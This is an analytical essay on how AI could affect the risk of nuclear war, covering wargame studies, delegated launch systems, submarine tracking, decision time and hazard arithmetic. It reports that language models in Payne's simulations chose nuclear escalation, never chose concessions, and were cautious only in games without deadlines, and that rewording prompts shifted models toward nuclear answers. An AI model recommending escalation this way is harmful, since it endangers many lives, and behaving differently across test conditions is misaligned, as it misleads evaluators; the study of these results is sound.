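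Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from a ladder of 30 options ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

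The 95% figure is the share of games, 20 of 21, in which at least one side reached the rung called "limited nuclear use" or a higher one. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two of the higher rungs are only threats to attack cities, and Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may therefore be somewhat lower. Payne also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, a milder result.

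The models chose nuclear use in a far smaller share of decisions than of games. Payne counts 28 choices at or above "limited nuclear use", excluding final turns, out of about 650 choices in the tournament. Final turns could add at most 42 more. If that count is complete, the models picked such an option between 4% and 11% of the time. A low rate per decision can produce a high rate per game, just as a small yearly risk adds up over a century. An average game had about 31 choices, and if each had an independent 10% chance of being at or above limited nuclear use, 96% of games would include at least one such choice.

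The models also differed. The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached at least a given level.

| Model | Limited nuclear use | Threat to attack cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because random accidents in the simulation push some nuclear-level actions one to three rungs higher than the player intended.

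The rules explain some of the escalation. A side that escalated further than its rival gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn. In the first-strike scenario, the models read in their prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. No humans played the same game, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained. Jensen and colleagues report that Lamparth and colleagues compared models directly with national-security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but that wargame had no nuclear options.

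Two of Payne's results are harder to attribute to the scoring. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 reached limited nuclear use or higher in all of its games with a stated deadline but in only 17% of those without one, so an evaluator who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called it cautious. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not be the only cause of the difference.

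Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test. They wrote 76 escalation scenarios with real nuclear-armed states as the decision-makers and asked eight models to pick one of five responses. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers. The gap between these figures and Payne's 95% shows how much the results depend on the set-up and the unit of counting.

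The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers for three models. An official who wanted support for a threat could repeat or reword the question until a model gave it.

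Results like these bear on one factor in the chain, the probability of dangerous advice, and only for the models and prompts tested. (Newer models have replaced all three of Payne's.) They don't measure how often real confrontations occur, because every simulation begins during one. They also don't show whether staff would pass the advice on or how far it would sway a president. The models in Payne's games played the leader, and he writes that no one proposes to give them that job. The experiments do show that a model can recommend nuclear escalation in fluent strategic language, and that restraint in one test is weak evidence of restraint in another.

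### Launch by machine

Delegation removes the leader from the last step. A state builds a launch system and switches it on, something meets the system's conditions for firing, and nobody stops it in time. The term is

added hazard = share of time switched on × unwanted triggers per year while on × P(nobody stops it)

In an invented example, a state has its system on 10% of the time, unwanted triggers occur at a rate of 2% per year while it is on, and people fail to stop one in four of them. The system then contributes 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or 0.05% per year. This average understates the risk while the system is on, when it adds 0.5% per year, half the background hazard in the running example.

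A delegated launch system can trigger an unwanted launch in two ways. It may falsely detect an attack, as a warning system may. Or it may correctly detect that an enemy has crossed a line, and carry out a threat that the leader would have abandoned when the time came.

The Soviet Perimeter system shows how much of a nuclear launch a state could automate with sensors and simple rules. It automated the detection of an attack, the conclusion that the leaders were dead and the transfer of their authority to an officer in a bunker. In the version Horowitz describes, it also fired communication rockets to spread the launch order. By most accounts, people still decided whether to switch it on and made the final decision to launch.

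Perimeter also required both an apparent nuclear explosion and a lost link to the leadership, so an ordinary false alarm of approaching missiles would not have been enough to trigger it. The conditions for launch would be met far more often if a machine fired on the warning alone. Such a machine would also depend on the interpretation of ambiguous signals, a task for which a state might use AI.

States could also delegate decisions to the weapon itself. Russia has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that would reportedly operate autonomously, though Horowitz notes disputes about how close it is to deployment. An uncrewed weapon has nobody on board to use their judgement when something goes wrong. But uncrewed craft that stayed at sea for months could reassure a state with few weapons that some would survive an attack, which could make it less hasty in a crisis.

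*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) describes a more aggressive motive for delegation than guaranteed retaliation. A threat to start a nuclear war against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The prospect of retaliation does not affect a computer's decision unless its programmers make it a factor. By handing the launch decision to a computer, a leader can make the threat more believable, as a driver in a game of chicken does by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

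Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether delegating launch to an AI system would make a nuclear threat more effective against the British. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russia's sensors detected the NATO action. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

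In the first study, with 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised participants' average estimate of the chance that Russia would follow through by 12.3 percentage points. It also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points. The share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20%. A second study, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

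The third study presented both versions to 117 members of parliament. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. Yet they did not find the automated threat more credible, and put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when the threat was automated, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

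This evidence on the temptation to automate is mixed. The theory most directly predicts that automation makes a threat more credible, but that effect did not appear among the people closest to real decisions. The scenario also removed the main practical obstacle, since a real government would have to persuade its enemies that the machine existed and was switched on. Even in the first study, 42% to 47% of the public still supported defying Putin, and if the other side defied a real automated threat, the machine would launch.

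### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

AI Frontiers argues that leaders will never hand the launch decision to AI, or follow its advice against their own view, because they have great confidence in their own judgement and this would be the most important decision of their lives. A democratic leader who proposed handing it over would face a public outcry, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, for example, the authority to launch rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission.

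According to the commentary, armies also have little need for AI in this role. AI helps them find and strike thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, whereas nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. There are also technical obstacles, since AI has no past nuclear wars to learn from and no reliable defence against an enemy who manipulates its inputs.

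Much of this convincingly explains why leaders have not delegated launch decisions, but it is weaker as a prediction. Published requests are unlikely to reveal a secret nuclear programme. Soviet leaders guarded their power closely and still developed Perimeter, because the alternative was no retaliation. Some American strategists, including Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for the United States to build its own version.

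The argument also leaves the other two routes open, since a leader can keep the decision and still base it on a false warning or a misleading assessment. In SIPRI's view, decision-support systems affect the risk more by undermining the conditions in which people can exercise judgement than by removing people. An article in War on the Rocks had likewise warned in 2024 that having humans in the loop would not be enough. Even if a president never uses an AI system, the analysts who write the morning briefing may, and the president's judgement will start from what they report. AI Frontiers itself lists errors in military AI among the ways people could blunder into war.

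Horowitz expects a state's willingness to take risks with AI to depend on how safe it believes its second-strike forces are. A government that is sure its submarines would survive has little to gain from a machine that retaliates on its own, but one that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a single strike has the motive that led to Perimeter. Delegated launch may well add nothing to the probability of nuclear war for most of the nine nuclear-armed states today, but that would change once a government that fears such a strike switched on a system of this kind.

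## Existing dangers that AI can make worse

Leaders who fear that a single strike could destroy their weapons may start a war without handing the decision to a machine. This danger has existed since the nuclear standoff began, and AI can make it and several others worse. AI Frontiers dismisses the idea that AI will launch nuclear weapons, but names three ways AI could already be making people more likely to launch them: arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

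The fear of a disarming strike goes back further in this debate. In 2017 the research organisation RAND held three workshops with nuclear specialists and AI researchers on how AI might affect the nuclear balance by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reported that participants set aside the Hollywood scenario of malevolent machines and worried more about AI that could find an enemy's missile launchers or advise leaders in a crisis.

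These amplifiers act on different steps of the same route. For a nuclear war that grows out of a crisis,

hazard from crises = crises per year × [P(first strike) + P(launch on a false warning)]

Here P(first strike) is the chance that one side in a given crisis knowingly uses nuclear weapons first. The other probability has factors of its own:

P(launch on a false warning) ≈ false alarms per crisis × P(alarm unresolved in time) × P(launch, if unresolved)

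The approximation holds as long as the result is small. An arms race raises the number of crises. AI that threatens second-strike forces raises P(first strike), and anything that shortens decision time raises the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when leaders must decide. Deception adds false signs of attack and makes leaders more likely to believe them, as do conventional attacks on equipment that nuclear forces also use.

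### An arms race and the number of crises

Arms races make nuclear war more likely when they cause confrontations that would not otherwise have happened. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles. Both beliefs were false, but AI Frontiers counts them among the causes of the Cuban missile crisis.

The commentary gives several reasons why a race over AI could be more frightening than earlier arms races. A country that trailed in older weapons could still hold off its rival. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29, yet its fleet fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States today with roughly 600 warheads against 3,700. But governments seem to see AI as a contest in which the runner-up loses everything and may never catch up. They also cannot count a rival's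 AI as they can count its ships, so they have to guess, and people who want money for weapons have a reason to overestimate.

It is unclear how much of this affects the rate of crises. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre disputed that military AI is an arms race. He noted that it takes up about 1% of the American defence budget, and he thinks the real competition is over which armed forces can learn to use it. This is a good objection to the idea of a spending race but a weaker one to the idea of a race driven by fear, since the release of a single Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, was enough to start Americans talking about a "Sputnik moment".

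There is firmer evidence of an arms race in the nuclear arsenals themselves. James Acton argues in *Technology Doctrine and the Risk of Nuclear War* that programmes to enlarge or modernise these arsenals are raising tensions between nuclear-armed states. AI is at most one cause of these programmes. SIPRI thinks China's build-up is probably partly a response to worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which analysts expect to become more autonomous.

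A build-up can also raise one factor while lowering the other. More Chinese missiles may cause more friction with the United States, but they also make China less afraid of a disarming strike, and so under less pressure to act quickly in a crisis. Russia's response to the same fear looks worse on both counts. According to Geist and Lohn, Russian leaders lost confidence that their mobile missiles would survive and reinvested in large missiles in fixed silos. These missiles are well suited to a first strike but also vulnerable to one, so in a crisis Russia would be under pressure to fire them before enemy warheads arrived.

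(A war that a state starts to stop a rival from gaining a lasting lead in AI is another matter, because without AI there would be no such lead.)

### Tracking the weapons that are meant to survive

Missile silos cannot be moved. As warheads became accurate enough to destroy them, nuclear powers came to rely on submarines and mobile launchers, which an attacker has to find first.

AI could help find missile launchers and submarines. Drones can watch an area for long periods, and software can combine their images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow a launcher almost in real time. Horowitz describes sensors laid in advance in narrow passages, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. Task Force Ocean, a programme of the US Office of Naval Research, sought to collect data about the sea and train software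 to track targets better than people can.

An attacker who finds a mobile launcher can still miss it, because the launcher keeps moving while the missile is in the air. If it can drive at 30 km/h across open ground, ten minutes after the last sighting it could be anywhere within 5 km, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After five minutes the area is only about 20 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the time.

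Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model of this chase. With a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to be confident of destroying a single launcher. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough, and even conventional weapons might be if they were only a few minutes away. So even an attacker with excellent software would have to station weapons close to the launchers. Moving them there could convince the other side that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

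Better tracking raises the chance of a first strike by lowering how sure leaders must be that the enemy is about to attack. As a rough illustration, suppose a country would suffer damage of 100 if it were hit first, and damage of D from retaliation if it struck first. If its leaders put the probability of an imminent attack at q, the expected damage is 100q from waiting and D from striking, so striking looks less damaging once q exceeds D/100. Against an enemy whose forces would mostly survive, D might be 95, and leaders would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. If they believed that their software had located most of the enemy's weapons, D might fall to 40, which would lower the threshold to 40%.

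The enemy can make the same calculation. It knows that its rival now needs less certainty to attack, so it has more reason to expect an attack, and it risks losing its own weapons if it waits. The example shows only the direction of the change, because real leaders also weigh many things it leaves out, including the horror of killing millions of people on a suspicion.

D is a belief that can be wrong. Geist and Lohn's central point is that a tracking system can be destabilising if rivals merely think it works. They add that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that fully works, because its owner may overrate it and risk an attack, while its target cannot be sure of being safe. The threat is also more credible if the attacker could use conventional weapons, because a conventional strike on missile launchers is a smaller step than a nuclear one.

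### Large arsenals and small ones

It is doubtful that AI could disarm a major power. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a group of studies on this question. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, means that each side could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Glaser points out that tens or low hundreds of warheads could destroy a society, so an attacker who destroyed most of a large arsenal would still face ruin. Together, the studies suggest that America's prospects of limiting the damage from a major power's retaliation are "poor and declining".

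The more launchers a country has to hide, the more likely it is that some will survive an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if there are ten and about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) if there are a hundred. On average, five of the hundred would survive.

Assuming that each launcher's risk of detection is independent makes the defender's forces look safer than they are. If the software learns to detect launchers under one type of camouflage, it may expose every launcher hidden that way. Variety protects against this, because a breakthrough in tracking trucks does not help find submarines. SIPRI therefore expects the second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, while smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and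 North Korea, may become more exposed.

Research on submarines supports the first half of that judgement. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. Only the use of AI to process sound from passive sonar offered a real, though incremental, improvement in detection. Sanchez concludes that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive today. Stefanick (2025) goes further and thinks that, given the geography and physics of the sea, new technologies are more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them over an extended time. Underwater drones, for instance, have little room for batteries and cannot easily transmit what they detect. Horowitz adds that even monitoring known chokepoints would take a very large number of sensors.

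Defenders can use AI too. One group at the RAND workshops, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on software that learns to produce convincing fakes, disagreed because states could use the same methods to fool the trackers. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI in deception.

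For the United States, Russia and China, then, the danger comes mainly from what governments believe, and technical studies reduce it only if those governments accept them. They may not, since Geist and Lohn found that Russian military analysts tended to assume the worst about current and future American capabilities. A state with only a few dozen weapons may be right to fear the worst. The probability of a first strike could therefore rise most in rivalries that involve the smaller arsenals.

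### The minutes available to check an alarm

Most false alarms are harmless because someone explains them in time. Drawing on earlier work on accidental war, Barrett and colleagues included in their fault tree a formula for the chance that no one explains a false alarm in time.

Let y be the average number of minutes that it takes to resolve an alarm, and w the number of minutes that leaders have. Assume that an open alarm is equally likely to be resolved at every moment, however long it has been open. Alarms are then resolved at a steady rate of 1/y per minute, so the argument that gave exp(−hT) as the chance of getting through T years without a war applies here too, with 1/y in place of h and w in place of T:

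P(unresolved) = exp(−w/y)

The table uses invented figures.

| Decision time, w | Unresolved if y = 5 minutes | Unresolved if y = 2.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 minutes | 14% | 2% |
| 5 minutes | 37% | 14% |
| 2 minutes | 67% | 45% |

If officers take five minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and decision time falls from 15 minutes to 5, the share of unresolved alarms rises from about 5% to 37%. This share depends only on the ratio of decision time to average resolution time, so AI that helped officers check alarms faster could make up for the lost time. They would have to resolve the average alarm in 1 minute 40 seconds to keep the share at 5% with only five minutes to decide.

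A sevenfold increase in unresolved alarms does not always raise the risk of war sevenfold. At the average American rate between 1977 and 1983, about 143 minor alarms a year, one country would have about eight during a three-week crisis. If its leaders would launch on one unresolved alarm in a hundred, the chance of a launch during the crisis rises nearly sevenfold, from 0.4% to 2.9%. If they would launch on the first unresolved alarm, the chance rises less than threefold, from 34% to 97%, because it was already high.

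The formula assumes that an alarm officers have failed to explain for ten minutes is as likely to be explained in the next minute as a new one. Barrett and colleagues list this assumption among those that need checking against data. In practice, officers probably resolve the easy alarms sooner, so the ones that remain are harder. If four alarms in five take 2.5 minutes on average and the rest take 15, the overall average is still five minutes, but 8% are unresolved after 15 minutes and 25% after five. Cutting the available time from 15 minutes to five then makes an unresolved alarm about three times as likely, instead of seven.

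The amount of decision time AI can take away is also limited. For a warning of land-based missiles during a crisis, Barrett and colleagues assumed that American leaders would most likely have about 20 minutes to decide and Russian leaders 16. For missiles from a nearby submarine, they assumed about three minutes for the Americans and effectively none for the Russians. If alarms took an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, the middle of their range, American officers would fail to resolve about 0.3% of alarms in time for land-based missiles and 40% for submarine missiles. Because Russian leaders facing an apparent submarine attack already have almost no time to decide, shortening decision time can do the most harm where leaders still have a quarter of an hour.

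### What shortens the time

The AI Frontiers commentary gives the example of hypersonic glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle. These weapons can steer around sensors and defences, so the target detects them later than ordinary intercontinental missiles, even though they are not much faster. The commentary estimates that this cuts the time to decide how to respond to less than ten minutes, and says that AI provides the control and navigation that make such flight possible.

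AI could plausibly shorten the time leaders have to decide, but it is only part of the cause. Horowitz treats hypersonic missiles as a separate technology that puts similar pressure on leaders. In his view, AI differs because it combines speed with overconfidence, since people under pressure can leave the judgement to a machine.

AI can also reduce the time available for nuclear decisions by speeding up conventional war. A government that fears losing such a war before it can carefully decide whether to use its nuclear weapons may adopt launch on warning or authorise commanders in advance to fire them. Horowitz also offers a counterargument, that nuclear war plans already assume a conventional war is going badly and time is short. The pressure would be greater between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, because their missiles can reach each other's territory quickly.

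Haste also affects the last factor, the probability that leaders launch when an alarm remains unresolved. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous American proposals of the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days, before advisers had discussed them fully. The crisis is good evidence that deliberation helped when the choice was between taking days and taking weeks. It is weaker evidence about the difference between five minutes and fifteen, because neither leaves time to talk through a bad idea.

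### Deception and shared equipment

A false sign of attack can come from disinformation as well as from a sensor. AI Frontiers reports that AI has greatly increased the scale of political disinformation, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to and shared AI-generated images online. China's armed forces have held war games on how to "break intelligence", to prepare for battles in which each side uses AI to distort what the other sees.

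Forged messages or images are dangerous because warning systems such as NORAD's considered strategic intelligence alongside sensor data. If forgeries persuaded intelligence officers that an enemy was preparing to strike, a single faulty sensor could then be enough to cause a false warning of attack. By contrast, a president who shares a fake picture is still far from believing that missiles have been launched. Forgery is much older than AI, so AI amplifies an existing risk by making forgery cheaper and better.

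Genuine signals can mislead as well. Analysts call it entanglement when nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same equipment. SIPRI gives several examples. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and some American stealth bombers can carry nuclear weapons or attack ships with conventional ones. Russia's Iskander launchers fire short-range missiles with either kind of warhead. In a conventional war, an enemy has good military reasons to attack such equipment, and the owner may conclude that the enemy is targeting its nuclear forces.

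AI can make this mistake more likely by making conventional attacks more effective, or by leading both sides to expect that they will be. SIPRI imagines a sophisticated cyberattack, carried out with AI, on a space system that supports both nuclear and conventional weapons. The victim might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

The more targets a military strikes, the more likely it is to hit part of a nuclear system unknowingly. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war against Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, with AI helping to find and sort them. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but a war against a nuclear-armed state could move at a similar pace. If one target in a thousand (an invented share) were part of a nuclear system and the attacker failed to recognise it, striking 10,000 targets would mean hitting ten such parts.

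Such attacks are especially risky during a crisis, when even an unexplained sensor failure can look like a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues quote an account of Russian military doctrine under which Moscow can consider a first strike if an enemy attacks key parts of Russia's early-warning or command systems.

According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to hit Russian strategic bomber bases and a strategic early-warning radar, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is evidence that attacks on such targets do not always lead straight to nuclear war. It is weaker evidence about a confrontation between nuclear powers, because Ukraine had no nuclear missiles to follow up the strikes. Russia did take the threat seriously. Its revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 explicitly includes uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

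### How AI could steady a crisis

Geist and Lohn did not expect AI to make every risk factor worse. Participants in their first workshop suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counterpart.

Besides more reliable early warning, AI could provide better intelligence. This would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, so a state that saw no preparations could relax. If allies also had better information, the United States might be able to reassure them with a smaller arsenal, which would make its rivals less afraid. Geist and Lohn also consider a state sharing its decision-support software with an adversary so that each would know what the other regarded as a provocation. They call this highly optimistic, because the adversary could use the software to stop just short of a provocation or look for ways to trick it.

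These benefits depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Both sides would need comparable intelligence, since the side with worse intelligence would otherwise feel exposed, and both would have to want peace. Officials would also have to trust the system, and it would have to be reliable. Even then, a government that thought it could predict its rival's reactions might take risks that uncertainty had previously discouraged.

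*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observes that most of the new literature on AI and war focuses more on risks and ethics than on how better information might help a state in bargaining. The number of papers that warn of danger is therefore a poor guide to how much AI multiplies existing dangers.

Geist and Lohn's workshop participants, like Horowitz, expected the risk to be greatest soon after AI made something new possible. If they were right, the multiplier could rise for some years and then fall, perhaps below 1.

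### Why nobody has measured the multiplier

The way these effects combine is easy to calculate with invented figures. In the earlier illustration, crises contribute 0.6% per year to a background hazard of 1.0%. Let 0.4% of that come from first strikes and 0.2% from launches on false warnings. Suppose that arms racing makes crises 1.2 times as frequent, threats to second-strike forces make a first strike in each crisis 1.2 times as likely, and shorter decision times and misperception together make a launch on a false warning 1.35 times as likely. The hazard from crises becomes

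1.2 × (0.4% × 1.2 + 0.2% × 1.35) = 0.9% per year

Including the unchanged 0.4% from false alarms in calm periods, the old routes contribute 1.3%, which gives the running example's multiplier of 1.3. No single increase is large. Arms racing has the broadest effect because it multiplies all the risks that arise in a crisis, while each of the other effects raises only one part of the total.

The evidence for these numbers is uneven. Physics and engineering give good reason to think that submarines will stay hidden for now. It is almost a matter of arithmetic that shorter decision time leaves more alarms unresolved, but the size of the effect depends on data that few people have. Leaders have passed on fake images, and drones have struck a warning radar. Two other claims rest on reasoning, supported by Cold War history and expert judgement: that an AI race will cause more crises, and that fear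 for second-strike forces will lead a government to strike first. States have too little experience with AI in this field to test either claim.

More years of observation will do little to show whether AI makes crises more frequent. Barrett and colleagues count between one and three US–Russian crises in 50 years, depending on which events qualify. If AI made crises 30% more frequent, the expected number over the next 50 years would rise by less than one, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Relations between the nuclear powers have also worsened for many reasons, and no method can yet separate the effect of algorithms from the effects of the war in Ukraine or the growth of China's arsenal.

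Some of the individual factors could be measured. An air force that installs new warning software could compare how long its officers took to resolve alarms before and after the change, which would show whether y had fallen and whether the exponential formula fits. NORAD must have had such records for decades, but it does not publish them.

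## Effects that are hard to sort

Records like NORAD's could show how much AI had changed a step toward war, but analysts would still have to decide whether to count the change in the multiplier or the added hazard. The three tests often give different results for effects that are partly new and partly old.

### An AI alarm that leaders believe only in a crisis

Suppose warning software that uses machine learning makes a mistake no older system could make, but leaders would act on it only in a crisis. Such a case is plausible because leaders may demand less evidence when they already expect an attack. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm times the United States and Russia would consider launching only if satellites and radar both indicated an attack, but that in a crisis either one might be enough.

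If k is the number of crises per year and v is the chance that the new kind of alarm turns a given crisis into a nuclear war, the software adds k × v to the hazard. With one crisis every 20 years and a 4% chance in each (both figures are invented), it adds 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 0.2% per year, which is the whole added hazard in the running example.

Whether this 0.2% risk would remain if the background hazard were zero depends on why the hazard was zero. The risk would remain if crises still broke out but governments always defused the old dangers, and it would disappear if there were no crises.

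The absence of nuclear war so far does not show whether the underlying risk has been high or low. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how smaller wars could draw in the great powers, argues that the Cold War stayed cold because governments managed a constantly high risk, sometimes only just. If so, AI that hampered communication in a crisis would be very dangerous. It would matter much less if there were little pressure towards war.

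Doubling the background hazard also gives mixed results. The AI risk doubles if the hazard rose because crises became twice as common, but stays the same if the hazard rose because ordinary radars became less reliable. The alarm counts as a new route under the remaining test, which is whether the chain of events could occur without AI.

Specifying a background variable resolves the conflict. An effect is additive relative to a variable if its contribution stays the same when that variable changes, and multiplicative if its contribution changes in proportion to it. The AI alarm is multiplicative relative to the frequency of crises and additive relative to the rate of radar faults.

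In the earlier illustration, crises contributed 0.6% per year to the background hazard. With one crisis every 20 years, each would have a 12% chance of ending in nuclear war by an old route. The AI alarm adds 4 percentage points to that 12%, which multiplies the risk from crises by 16/12, or about 1.33. Both descriptions are correct, and they give different results only when something else changes.

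| Change | Old routes in crises | AI alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% per year | 0.2% per year |
| Half as many crises | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Old routes half as likely to turn each crisis into war | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Both changes cut the old risk by the same amount, but only a fall in the number of crises reduces the AI risk. The alarm still counts as a new route, so its 0.2% belongs in the added hazard, *a*. But *a* then varies with the number of crises. It is also harder to say how much of the harm to attribute to AI, because the harm requires both a crisis and the software.

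AI can also change the background variable, the chance of a crisis, which Barrett and colleagues treat as fixed outside their model. Baum and colleagues note that a false alarm can create "one-sided tensions", in which only one state feels threatened. If an AI alarm in calm times led a state to put its forces on alert, its rival might do the same. The two would then be in a crisis, and their leaders might believe the next alarm. An analyst would have to choose a background variable from earlier in the causal chain, such as the number of political disputes between the two states.

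### Fourteen scenarios or fifteen

Whether a route is new also depends on how much detail an analyst uses to describe it. Barrett's 2016 report for RAND describes three pathways to an inadvertent nuclear conflict between the United States and Russia. The broader model by Baum and colleagues has 14 scenarios in four groups.

| Group | Scenarios | An incident on their list |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional first strike | A direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis, each escalating either intentionally or inadvertently (six) | In 1962 a mistaken launch alarm sent nuclear bombers in Wisconsin towards the runway |
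| Nuclear explosion that is not an act of war | An unauthorised detonation, a weapon built by a non-state group, an accident at home or an accident abroad (four) | In 1961 a bomber lost a wing over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs |
| False alarm from a real event | A military exercise or a nonmilitary event (two) | In 1960 a new American radar system took the rising moon for Soviet missiles |
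| False alarm without any event | Human error or a technology glitch (two) | In 1979 a technician loaded a training tape into a live warning computer |

False alarms from AI warning software would fit the existing categories in this list. Mistaking fuel deliveries for preparations to attack would be a false alarm caused by a real event, military or not, and finding a pattern in meaningless noise would be a technology glitch. Critics of AI worry about false confidence, which also occurred in 1960, when the radar reported the moon as an attack with "99.9 percent certainty". NORAD doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York.

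In the 14-scenario model, a "flash war" would still be a crisis or a conventional war that escalates inadvertently, only much faster, although it sounds more like a fifteenth scenario. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes it in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) as the military equivalent of the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that they do great harm before any human understands what is happening.

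Delegated launch is the best candidate for a fifteenth scenario. In every scenario in the model, the state believes either that it faces a serious threat or that a nuclear attack has already begun. A machine with the authority to launch could start a war while its government believed neither. The launch would still be authorised, because the leaders would have approved the conditions for it in advance. But an analyst could broaden the word "belief" to include the machine's classification of its signals, which would make the launch another false alarm. Baum and colleagues say that their model can easily accommodate more scenarios, so the count is partly a matter of convention.

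Whether a chain of events could occur without AI depends on how much detail the description includes. A launch caused by a learned model misreading fuel deliveries requires AI, but the same event described only as a launch caused by a false alarm does not. With enough detail, every chain is new, because no two false alarms occur in identical circumstances. Tests that change the background hazard are more reliable here, provided that the analyst specifies which variable is changed. For example, if engineers eliminated every ordinary glitch, the learned model would still misread the deliveries, however the mistake was classified.

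The coarse description is better for attribution. To find out how much AI has raised the risk, an analyst compares a world with AI to one without it, which requires categories that exist in both. Suppose technology glitches contribute 0.05% per year to the risk, and a state then replaces its old warning software with a learned model. The new software prevents glitches that contributed 0.02 percentage points and introduces others that contribute 0.1, so the category grows to 0.13%, an increase of 0.08 points. An analyst who instead listed every detailed route and attributed to AI those containing an AI error would get an increase of 0.1 points, because the list would leave out the old routes that AI had closed.

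To remove the new errors and keep the improvement, engineers have to know whether a false alarm came from simulated training data, a forged signal or a model shared between two sensors. Baum and colleagues draw some of their distinctions for similar practical reasons. They separate human error from glitches because training and morale affect the first and the choice of equipment affects the second. They separate military exercises from nonmilitary events partly because exercises become more common when tensions rise and events like a moonrise do not. A good rule is to split a category when its parts call for different remedies or depend on different background variables.

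Ignoring that rule leads to bad forecasts. If better hardware halved the ordinary glitches, the AI errors would still contribute 0.1% and the remaining ordinary glitches 0.015%, for a total of 0.115%. A forecaster who treated the glitch category's growth from 0.05% to 0.13% as a multiplier of 2.6 would instead predict a total of 0.065%.

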